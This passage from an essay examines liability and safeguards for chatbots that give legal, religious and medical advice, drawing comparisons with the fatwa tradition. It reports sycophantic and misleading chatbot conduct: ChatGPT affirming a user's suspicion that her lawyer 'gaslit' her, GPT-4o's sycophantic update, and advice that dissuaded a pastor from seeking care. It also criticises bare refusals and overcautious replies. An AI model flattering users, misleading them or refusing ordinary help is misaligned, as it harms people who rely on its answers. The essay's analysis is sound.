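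Their research shows how an answer can mislead even after careful vetting. Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, discusses two of their examples, both involving an IRS tool that asks taxpayers a series of questions:

- An employee asks whether she can deduct the cost of a business degree. The tool gives an answer that seems to allow the deduction and adds at the end that employees can no longer deduct such expenses. If she enrols because she missed that sentence, she still cannot deduct the fees.
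- A student with a swimming scholarship has to say how much of it was payment for services. She answers "all", because the award requires her to stay fit for competitions, and the tool tells her to pay tax on it. That may be wrong. If she discovers the mistake too late, she cannot use the tool's answer to get more time to correct her return.

In both examples, the tool's question looks like a simple question of fact, but the user has to make a legal judgment to answer it. A mufti who asked the student about her scholarship would have been trying to decide himself whether it was payment.

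The IRS does issue letter rulings, which taxpayers can generally rely on. The taxpayer submits all the relevant facts and the legal arguments, and pays a fee. If the IRS agrees, the ruling protects her as long as her account was complete and she did what she had described. A letter ruling resembles a fatwa that states the facts it assumes, except that it binds the government. But people who can afford to apply usually have a tax adviser already, while those who use the free tool get a nonbinding answer.

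Blank and Osofsky recommend that agencies stand by their tools' fixed statements, let users cite any answer from the tools as a defence against penalties, and let them download a record of the conversation. UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* reports that the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, adopted 20 of their recommendations. The Conference cannot compel agencies to follow them.

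Agencies may not find the mistakes on their own. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) found that the IRS had never assessed the accuracy of the chat tools in its debt collection service, though it had made the live chat permanent in 2025. The agency's usage statistics showed one employee handling 603 conversations at once, in a system that allows three. The IRS accepted all nine of the auditors' recommendations. It has been more careful about generative AI, which employees should not use to make binding determinations, according to TaxProf Blog's *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

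New York City took a bigger risk, because nobody could approve a generative chatbot's answers in advance. After the first press reports, the city added a warning not to use the replies as legal advice, improved some answers and limited the topics. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed its cost as a possible saving. The city had taken it down by 4 February. This protects future café owners, but the city had no list of the people it had already misinformed and made no public announcement to reach them.

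### Developers and the unauthorized practice of law

The most important American case against a developer was brought by Nippon Life, which never used the chatbot itself. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her that the release she had signed prevented this. According to the allegations recounted in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), she then gave the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT answered that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings, one of which cited an invented case.

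The insurer sued OpenAI in March 2026 for $10.3 million. Its complaint, Nippon Life (2026), accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that widens access to justice, and that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that interference requires. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its tool and that the relevant intent is OpenAI's. The case was still pending in October.

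OpenAI can consistently claim that ChatGPT is useful and that it has no intentions, since both are true of a legal textbook, though Kalish thinks the claims conflict. OpenAI's position is harder to defend because, according to the insurer Nippon, ChatGPT read a woman's correspondence and drafted her motion, which a textbook cannot do. If so, it gave much more help than the assistance with divorce forms that Florida forbade Marilyn Brumbaugh to give. Nippon's case also has a weakness, because it sued under an Illinois law written for unlicensed individuals rather than a separate 1917 law that forbids corporations to provide legal services.

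Courts have treated software as legal practice before. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court in California held that the owners of a website that prepared bankruptcy papers had practised law without a licence. The website chose which property the user could keep, decided where each piece of information belonged, and claimed to know the law. In Texas, a judge banned a legal software package in 1999, but the legislature then exempted software that clearly tells users it is no substitute for a lawyer.

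New York's Senate Bill 7263 would do the opposite of the Texas law. Holland & Knight's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* explains that the bill would forbid proprietors to let their chatbots give substantive advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave it. Users could sue for their actual losses. Proprietors would also have to tell users that they were dealing with AI, but the law firm Dechert notes that this notice would not remove liability. Proprietors include anyone who owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not developers that only license the underlying model to someone else. OpenAI would therefore be liable for ChatGPT but not for a tenants' helpline that another company built on its model.

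The Bloomberg Government commentary *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that the bill leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. The objection is sound, though courts have had to make the same guess about human advisers for decades. A greater danger is that companies would respond by refusing to answer useful questions from people who cannot afford a lawyer. The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 and has not moved since (LegiScan, *NY S07263*, 2025). It will lapse at the end of the year unless the legislature passes it.

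### Is a wrong answer a defective product?

Under product liability law, an injured person can often win by showing that a product was defective and that the defect hurt her, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that Nippon's lawsuit belongs under product liability law because OpenAI built a system with nothing to stop it from moving from giving legal information to practicing law.

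American courts have been reluctant to treat false information as a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, a Florida judge similarly ruled that the claim could proceed if it concerned defects in the app's design, but not if it concerned the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so nobody tested this distinction at trial. It would be hard to apply to the café owner's case, because the answer about tips is an expression, but a lawyer could call the failure to search the labor code a design defect.

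The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Its preamble adds that information is not a product. Under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice had already decided that a newspaper was not a defective product when its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Judges will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is more like the software or the column. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but abandoned it in 2025.

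Either way, product liability covers few mistakes about obligations. The European directive allows compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and American courts also generally exclude purely financial losses. A diabetic who fasts on a chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital might have a claim, but the café owner would not, because she lost only money.

### The small print and the sales pitch

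Companies protect themselves mainly through their terms. OpenAI's usage policy, as revised in October 2025, forbids using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified professional to review the output when businesses use its models to advise consumers on law, health or finance. Under Google's terms, users should not rely on its AI for professional advice. OpenAI's standard terms also cap its liability to an American user at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater.

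These rules fit poorly with how people use the products. When news of OpenAI's revision spread, the company said nothing had changed and ChatGPT would continue to help people understand legal and health information. A few months later it launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, and said the product is not for diagnosis or treatment. A user who sees an answer based on her own blood tests has some reason to give more weight to the invitation to connect her records than to the disclaimer.

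In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim that ChatGPT had defamed him, partly because its warnings meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. The reader was a journalist who quickly doubted the output, so the ruling is weaker authority for cases where the reader believes it. The same year, the Federal Trade Commission required the company DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for advertising "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer.

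Another limit of disclaimers is that they bind only the people who accept them. Nippon never agreed to OpenAI's terms, and neither did the states now suing the company. Florida sued in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable and failed to warn of its dangers, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Eight more states sued in October, accusing OpenAI of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. If the states win, courts will have judged ChatGPT by how OpenAI presented it.

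New York's legislature passed a bill requiring AI companies to warn users that their answers may be inaccurate, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November 2026. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that Hochul thought the bill too broad because it would also have covered art and fiction, and so might have violated free speech. The experiment with warning banners on sycophantic chatbots suggests that users may not have lost much protection.

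### Religious and moral advice

Almost none of this law applies to a chatbot that misstates a religious duty. Senate Bill 7263 covers licensed professions, and no American state licenses rabbis or imams. The companies' policies on licensed advice do not apply for the same reason. A 2025 Illinois law that restricts AI therapy exempts religious counselling.

American courts also avoid deciding what a religion requires, because the Constitution forbids the government to take sides in matters of faith. This would stop a claim like Moffatt's over religious advice almost at once. To show that a chatbot wrongly told a woman her divorce was valid in Jewish law, her lawyer would have to prove what Jewish law requires, and rabbis may disagree. Courts have been just as unwilling to set a standard of competence for clergy. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held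 that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist.

Judges can still decide facts that surround the religious question. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), the Supreme Court said that a jury may not decide whether a religious claim is true, but may decide whether the person making the claim believed it. A court could therefore punish a company that falsely advertised that a council of scholars had approved its chatbot's answers. It could probably also decide whether a resolution contains the words a chatbot attributed to it, since that only requires reading the document.

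A lawsuit by a Florida pastor, Scott Winters, may test how far medical questions can be separated from religious ones. Winters claims that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice and talked him out of seeking care weeks before a nearly fatal blood clot. Engadget's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor* reports that it also appealed to his faith, telling him that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail." OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. A court can hear expert testimony on whether his symptoms were an emergency but not on God's design, even if that sentence persuaded him to stay at home.

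Countries where the state supervises religion are less reluctant to regulate religious rulings. A 2025 Egyptian law allows only approved institutions and scholars to issue public fatwas, and others who issue them face fines or prison. Its drafters had people in mind, and it is unclear whom a prosecutor would charge if a foreign company's chatbot told an Egyptian that her fast was invalid.

People who rely on moral advice have even less protection, since there is no text to check the advice against and often no loss that a court could measure. If a man moves his mother into a care home because a chatbot said it was right, and later regrets it, he has nobody to sue. The same would be true if the advice had come from a friend or a priest, though they would at least have to face him afterwards.

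## Which safeguards should carry over to AI, and in what form?

Courts can do little for someone who has already acted on bad religious or moral advice from a chatbot, so most of the protection has to come before the person acts. Developers can build some of it into their systems, and fatwa councils, rabbinical courts and bar associations could supply more. Most of the older safeguards had a practical purpose that a chatbot can serve differently. The biggest change is in how many people receive the same answer.

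### One mistake and a million readers

When the mufti in Lahore gave a Peshawar farmer the wrong rate of alms, a second letter corrected the error. A chatbot that made the same error could give the wrong rate to every farmer who asks.

Suppose a million people ask about alms, and each adviser has a 5 percent chance of misunderstanding the rule. If 10,000 muftis answer 100 people each and make their mistakes independently, about 50,000 people get a wrong answer, almost certainly between 43,000 and 57,000. If everyone asks one model that always gives the same answer, there is a 95 percent chance that nobody is misled and a 5 percent chance that all million are. The average is still 50,000. Real models fall between the two cases, because their answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance.

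A shared mistake is also harder to notice. Farmers who consult different muftis may compare notes and find that the rates differ, but farmers who use the same chatbot will probably agree and feel reassured. Asking the same model again gives them little independent check on its answer.

Skovgaard-Petersen distinguishes between private and public fatwas. A chatbot's answer reads like a private fatwa but reaches as many people as a public one, so in practice it works much like a general rule. However, people can't look up a model's rule on alms before it applies to them, as they can with a statute. Someone has to ask the model first, preferably in many different wordings.

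Thorough checking is worth paying for when an answer will reach many people. Suppose it takes £2,000 of scholars' time to check an answer, a wrong answer costs each questioner £100, and a mufti and an AI model each have a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If the mufti will answer 100 people, the expected harm is £500, so the check costs more than it saves. If the model will answer a million people, the expected harm is £5 million. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document that Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, notes that copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes add up.

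Errors are also easier to repair at scale. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not tested specifically for sycophancy and released the update because its other results looked good. Nobody could have changed the answers of ten thousand muftis in three days. But the withdrawal only affected later conversations, so it did nothing for a user who had already sent an angry letter with the model's encouragement.

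### Fit for one subject

Al-Nawawi let a man who had mastered inheritance law give fatwas on that subject alone. Chatbots need such a rule more than muftis did, because they write as fluently about subjects they handle badly as about those they handle well.

A named body could certify a specific AI system for a specific subject. A Malaysian fatwa council might certify one system for Shafi'i inheritance law, and a state bar might certify another for eviction notices. Examiners should test the system with questions that real people have asked, including some that omit an important fact, to see whether it asks for that fact. They should also include questions just outside the subject, which the system should decline.

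Such an examination has to be large. If examiners mark a random sample of 300 answers and find no serious mistakes, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent, because a system with a 1 percent rate would produce 300 answers without a serious mistake only about one time in twenty. But a 1 percent rate would mean 10,000 serious mistakes in a million answers. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 30,000 answers with no serious mistakes. For common questions with serious consequences, examiners would do better to approve the substance of the answer and then check that the system keeps to it.

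The certificate would also have to lapse when the developer changes the model. Software could repeat the old questions overnight, so scholars would only need to read the answers that changed. This would still cost money that small religious communities may not have.

Supervising services by risk has a legal precedent. In 2020 the Utah Supreme Court opened a "regulatory sandbox" that let companies offer legal services, including through software, that the usual rules would have forbidden. A new office sorted these services by risk and collected data on harm, looking for customers who got a wrong legal result, failed to use their rights, or bought a service they did not need.

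A body that certifies systems may favour its own opinions or protect its members' fees. Allowing several bodies to certify would reduce this danger, and so would keeping uncertified systems legal as long as they do not claim approval. Certifying advice on personal moral questions is harder because no body has an agreed set of answers. Examiners could still test a system's habits, such as whether it considers the other person's side of a quarrel.

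### Whose rule is it?

A system that is not fit to apply a rule can still report one, as al-Nawawi's memoriser could. The report should name the authority, the date, and the school or jurisdiction. A correct account of New York law is of little use to a tenant in Texas, who may lose a great deal by relying on it if the chatbot doesn't say which state it applies to.

In its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) told models to describe the significant views on a disputed question and give each one space in proportion to its acceptance and supporting evidence. This suits an argument about taxes, but a Muslim who follows the Hanbali school of law and asks about praying for someone buried abroad wants the Hanbali position, however few people hold it. The system should ask which school he follows or name the school it has assumed.

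OpenAI also let companies that build on its models replace the balanced default with a single point of view, and noted that users might not know about the change. A Hanafi organisation can therefore build a Hanafi assistant, which seems reasonable as long as the assistant displays the school's name.

Magisterium AI, a Catholic service launched in 2023, offers one example of reporting. It searches a collection of Church documents and cites the ones its answer relies on. Anthropic's approach also allows such answers, since Askell and colleagues do not treat explaining what a religious teaching means to believers as endorsing it.

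Reporting protects the questioner less than it appears to, because she may still misapply the report to her own case. The system can reduce this risk by saying which fact about her it has not checked, though people are more likely to skim a longer answer. Many Muslims also don't know which school they follow, so asking them about it may be an obstacle. For them, the system would do better to name the main fatwa body in their country and give its position.

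### Questions first, then conditions

A chatbot can ask for missing facts more patiently than a busy mufti, and a user may tell it things she would not tell an imam. Deciding what to ask is harder. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the model was to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If someone asked for colleges in Rochester, the model was to assume Rochester, New York, and mention that there are other Rochesters. A wrong guess about an insulin dose is much more harmful, so the model should ask in that case.

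When the user cannot supply a fact, a conditional answer is the next best option. But each unknown yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases, so five unknowns give thirty-two, too many to expect a user to read. The system should therefore ask about the facts that change the result most and state the rest as assumptions.

Legal experts have given similar advice. In *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But...* (2024), Cheong and colleagues held workshops with 20 legal experts on how a chatbot should respond to realistic legal problems. The experts mostly wanted it to help people find the relevant information and the right questions to ask, without giving a definite legal judgment.

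Chatbots can also lose facts the user has given. OpenAI warned in 2025 that ChatGPT may drop parts of a very long conversation, and that the user may not know which parts are gone. A woman who mentioned her insulin at the start could later get an answer that doesn't account for it. Stored memories may help, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 revision adds a section on how models should use them. But memories go out of date, for example when a doctor changes the dose. A system that relies on an old fact should repeat it so that the user can correct it.

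Some medieval jurists disliked conditional answers because they showed dishonest people which facts to claim. Chatbots make this problem worse because a user can start again with a different story. A user who lies usually deceives only himself, but the system should be more careful when someone else could lose a right, as in a disputed divorce. Users may also misjudge a legal question that looks factual, like the student who had to say whether her swimming scholarship was payment for services. The system should ask what the scholarship required her to do and work out the legal category itself.

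### Somewhere else to go

A mufti could honourably say "I don't know" because the questioner could go to another mufti. A chatbot's refusal often ends with advice to consult a professional, which gives the user almost no information. A usable referral includes the name of an office that handles this kind of question, what to bring, how soon to go, and any safe step the user can take meanwhile. For example, a tenant who has received an eviction notice needs the address of the court's help desk and a warning that the deadline may be only days away.

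Under Claude's constitution, businesses that use Claude can restrict what it discusses. It should still tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk. This is a sensible minimum. A full referral requires an up-to-date directory and someone to decide who is listed. A company could sell listings, and a religious body could leave out its rivals. Publishing the criteria for inclusion would help with both problems.

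In 2025, OpenAI ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Al-Nawawi would probably have agreed with this order. But the ranking alone does not determine how sure a model should be before it answers.

### Corrections and compensation

A company that kept the right records could send a message to users it had misled, whereas al-Hasan ibn Ziyad had to hire a crier to find the stranger he had misled. For each answer about an obligation, the company could record the user's question, the facts assumed, the source, the model's version and the date, and give the user a copy. The user could also choose to hear about corrections. If a fatwa council later found that the system had been giving the wrong rate of alms, the company could search its records and write to the people affected.

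Keeping a record of who asked what, so that users can be told about corrections, puts their privacy at risk. A list of people who have asked about abortion, apostasy or an affair would be dangerous if the wrong people obtained it, and some of them asked a machine because they did not want anybody to know. The company could instead leave the record on the user's own device and publish correction notices, which the device would check against the record. Users who delete their records would miss the notices, but that should be their choice.

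People would also learn to ignore notices if they received too many. Al-Nawawi's distinction between decisive and debatable mistakes is a good way to limit them. A wrong deadline, an invented quotation or a condition left out of a contract deserves a notice, but a change in which of two respectable opinions the system prefers does not. Under OpenAI's 2025 instructions, a model should admit a significant error as soon as possible. That helps during a conversation, but the admission cannot reach a user who has closed it.

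The company should also be liable when it has been careless. It would make sense to hold it to the standard of reasonable research that applies to lawyers. For a chatbot, carelessness could mean releasing it for tax questions without testing it, or leaving a known error in place. The service would name the responsible company before the user asks anything, and that company would carry insurance. If the café owner lost money because a certified system misstated the law on tips, she would know where to send her claim.

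American courts could not easily award compensation for wrong religious advice, since they will not decide what a religion requires. But they enforce awards by rabbinical courts when both sides have agreed to arbitration. A company could promise in its terms to accept the decision of the body that certified its system. Compensation would cover a ruined stock of vinegar or an invalid contract reasonably well, but it could not make up for a year in which someone wrongly believed she was divorced.

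Liability might lead companies to block legal and religious questions. Capping payments and protecting those who carried out the required tests would reduce the pressure to do so, but people with large losses would recover less. Free services run by charities would probably need a shared fund, because a single claim could force one to close.

### What to leave behind

A mufti had to be a Muslim, and the *Manusmriti* required those giving rulings to be Brahmins. A community may want such rules for its own service, and a synagogue is entitled to insist that an observant rabbi sign whatever its chatbot tells members. Outside the community, these rules serve no purpose. A hospital that uses software to report what Jewish law allows at the end of life needs an accurate report, whether or not the programmer keeps the Sabbath. A state should not forbid software from explaining a religion's law on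 the ground that the software does not belong to that religion. Users need to know whether they are using a community's own service or one that reports its law from outside.

A professional monopoly also needs a better justification than protecting the profession's income. In English legal aid work, a licence to practise law was a poor guide to quality. If a chatbot passes a fair test on tenants' rights, a bar association that still wants to ban it should have to show what harm the ban prevents.

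Two other practices should not carry over to AI either. One is the rule against asking a second sage, at least where its purpose was to protect the first sage's honour. A model has no honour to protect, so users should feel free to check its answers elsewhere. The other is misleading people to deter them from wrongdoing. Ibn Abbas told a man he suspected of planning a murder that murderers cannot repent. He could at least see the man in person, whereas a model would be guessing from text and would sometimes send a repentant person away in despair. OpenAI's default in 2025 was that a model should not tell even a white lie to make someone feel better, and the same rule should apply to lies meant to deter.

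### How much can a scholar supervise?

Many of the religious bodies that reject AI muftis accept AI as a scholar's assistant. Forms of human supervision differ greatly in how well they protect people.

Scholars can write every answer in advance. In 2019, Dubai's religious affairs department launched a "virtual ifta" service that began with about 200 questions on prayer. The answers are as reliable as the scholars who wrote them, as long as the software matches each question to the right answer. Few users with a complicated problem will find it on the list.

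Scholars can also read each draft before it goes out, which keeps a person responsible for the ruling. But a mufti who spends ten minutes on each draft can read 48 in an eight-hour day, so a service with 100,000 questions a day would need more than 2,000 muftis. Muftis would be strongly tempted to approve drafts without reading them properly, and a signature given that way would mislead people more than no signature.

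Sorting the questions is more practical. The system answers those that scholars have already settled and sends new or dangerous ones to a person, while scholars check a random sample of its answers. This works only if the system can recognise a new case, a skill al-Nawawi required even of his lowest grade of mufti. Examiners should test that skill separately, for example by changing one legally important fact in a familiar question.

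Delay is the other weakness. A three-day wait is fine for a question about a mortgage but useless to someone who asks an hour before dawn whether to fast. Any supervised service needs interim answers for urgent questions, which scholars can write in advance.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents already address some of these safeguards. A 2025 OpenAI document told models to describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives on moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a stance. However, they were told to speak plainly about violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery. In the document's example of a user who asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, a good reply leaves the decision to her and helps her think about what has changed, while "Honestly? Yes" counts as a violation.

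This is close to the opposite of al-Nawawi's rule that a mufti must not reply only that scholars differ. Each approach suits a different kind of question. The woman with the boyfriend has no code to apply and will live with the result, so Hills's case for understanding one's own reasons is strong. Someone who has chosen to live by Hanafi law and asks whether her marriage needs a guardian has already made the moral decision, and a survey of four schools doesn't answer her question. A model should be neutral between traditions but give a definite answer within the one the user has chosen, to the extent that the tradition has a settled answer.

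In 2025, OpenAI told its models to give information on law, medicine and finance but stop short of definitive advice that a licensed professional should give. It also treated a bare refusal as a failure. A model asked whether to buy a company's shares was supposed to explain that most people do better with broad funds and offer to look up the arguments on both sides. An even better example concerns dizziness on standing up, where the model should give the usual cause and describe when to see a doctor, without announcing a diagnosis.

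In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. One of them, care, includes attention to the circumstances of those affected and to relevant social and professional norms (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The reference to professional norms could matter a good deal when a user asks for a psak, because the relevant norms are then presumably a posek's, which include asking about need and loss.

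The revision also deals with autonomy. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI wants a model to raise consequences that a user may have overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as her decision. A mufti would not object to that on personal matters. Mowshowitz found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases.

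Anthropic relies more on character and judgment than on rules. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then allow for differences such as often being unable to verify whom it is talking to or pause to consult a colleague. On divisive political and social questions, it should by default be even-handed and not volunteer an opinion. Al-Nawawi used both methods, first describing the mufti's character and then giving him detailed rules for writing on the sheet. Rules are easier for an outsider to test, but judgment works better in unforeseen cases.

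Instructions do not guarantee behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how they should behave, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. According to KIberblick, OpenAI still concedes that its models do not fully reflect the Model Spec. The web edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* carries a similar warning, and adds that some specialised models do not fully fit the document. These documents also govern only what a model does, so other arrangements must provide an outside examiner and someone to pay for mistakes.

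### Insulin and the fast

Consider again the 58-year-old woman who injects insulin, lives alone and asks whether she must fast in Ramadan. A poor answer might read:

> Yes, you should fast. Insulin injections do not break the fast, so your fast will be valid.

The second sentence accurately reports a real fatwa from Egypt, but that fatwa answered a different question. The answer contains no source, no question about her health, and no sign that anything depends on it.

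An over-cautious answer avoids that mistake:

> I can't give religious or medical advice. Please consult a qualified scholar and your doctor.

If her family and neighbours are all fasting, she will probably fast too. Declining to answer her has not kept her safe, and she doesn't know there was anything to worry about.

Her age and the fact that she takes insulin are not enough to judge the risk of fasting. In 2021 the International Diabetes Federation and the Diabetes and Ramadan International Alliance published a points system for doctors, in which a score of up to 3 means low risk and a score above 6 means high risk. If she has well-controlled type 2 diabetes, has no complications, and takes one long-acting injection a day, she scores 1.5. If she instead takes several injections of mixed insulin a day (3 points) and has recently had a severe fall in blood sugar (5.5 points), she scores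 8.5. The system counts a lack of support at home only for people over 70, but a doctor might still worry that nobody would find her if she collapsed.

The religious sources also have to be consistent with the medical ones. The Fiqh Academy's 2009 resolution used four risk groups and required the lower two, including people at moderate risk, to fast. The 2021 system has three groups and treats the safety of fasting at moderate risk as uncertain. A model that combines the two without mentioning their dates could tell a woman at moderate risk that she has a duty to fast when her doctor advises against it.

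A good answer might read:

> It depends on your risk, and I don't know that yet. In 2009 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy held that diabetics at high risk must not fast and that those at lower risk must. Medical guidance has changed since then, so your diabetes team would need to tell you which group you are in now. Which insulin do you take, and how often? Has your blood sugar dropped badly in recent months? Do you have kidney or heart disease, or any other complication? I'd ask you not to skip or change a dose in order to fast. If you can't reach your team before the fast begins, it's safer to eat tomorrow and call them in the morning. Jurists excuse a sick person who has good reason to fear harm, and if you can fast safely after all, you can make up the day after Ramadan. If you are ever fasting and your sugar falls below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), or you feel shaky or confused, it's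 important to break the fast at once and take sugar.

The response would end with the phone number of a fatwa office in her country and an offer to give the position of her own school of law. If she answers the three questions, the system can tell her that a recent severe fall in blood sugar suggests high risk, and that she should not fast unless her doctor has cleared her.

The instruction to eat tomorrow comes closest to a ruling, and a strict jurist might object that no machine should issue it. The reason for it is that she could die if she fasts when she shouldn't, whereas if she eats when she could have fasted safely, she only has to make up one day. A fatwa council and a panel of doctors could approve the instruction in advance, because it will be much the same for everyone who injects insulin and cannot reach a doctor before dawn. The council would then be answerable for the ruling,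 and the model would only deliver it.

### People with no one else to ask

Every safeguard has drawbacks, and critics of caution argue that these fall mostly on the poor and isolated. Without a chatbot's imperfect answer, a poor tenant with no lawyer may have to guess, and developers know this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives wide access to AI as a core reason for having a Model Spec, and Askell and colleagues treat unhelpful caution as having real downsides and never as automatically safe.

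Some of OpenAI's examples from 2025 show how caution can go wrong. In one, a user reports a strong smell of gas in the kitchen, and the approved reply suggests that the user "might consider leaving the area immediately", when it should tell them to leave now.

The objection applies only to safeguards that can leave a user without an answer. Declining to answer can do this, and so can a ban on untested systems or liability so heavy that companies withdraw. These measures need a strong justification where people have few alternatives. Naming the source, stating the assumptions and sending corrections take only a little of the user's time.

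Advice can also be worse than nothing. The immigrants who paid *notarios* for hopeless applications would have been safer with no advice, because the applications brought them to the government's attention. People with nobody else to ask are also the least likely to have a mistake caught, since no lawyer or rabbi will see it later. If a wealthy user gets a bad answer about a trust, her solicitor will probably catch it.

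Both points favour making caution depend on what other help is available, as al-Nawawi did for places without a mufti and American lawyers' rules do for emergencies. A chatbot can ask whether the user can reach someone in time. If she can, it should prepare her for that conversation. If she can't, it should give its best answer, with its source and assumptions, and begin with whichever step is easiest to undo. Some people will claim to have nobody just to get a quicker answer, but turning away the tenant whose deadline is tomorrow would be much worse.
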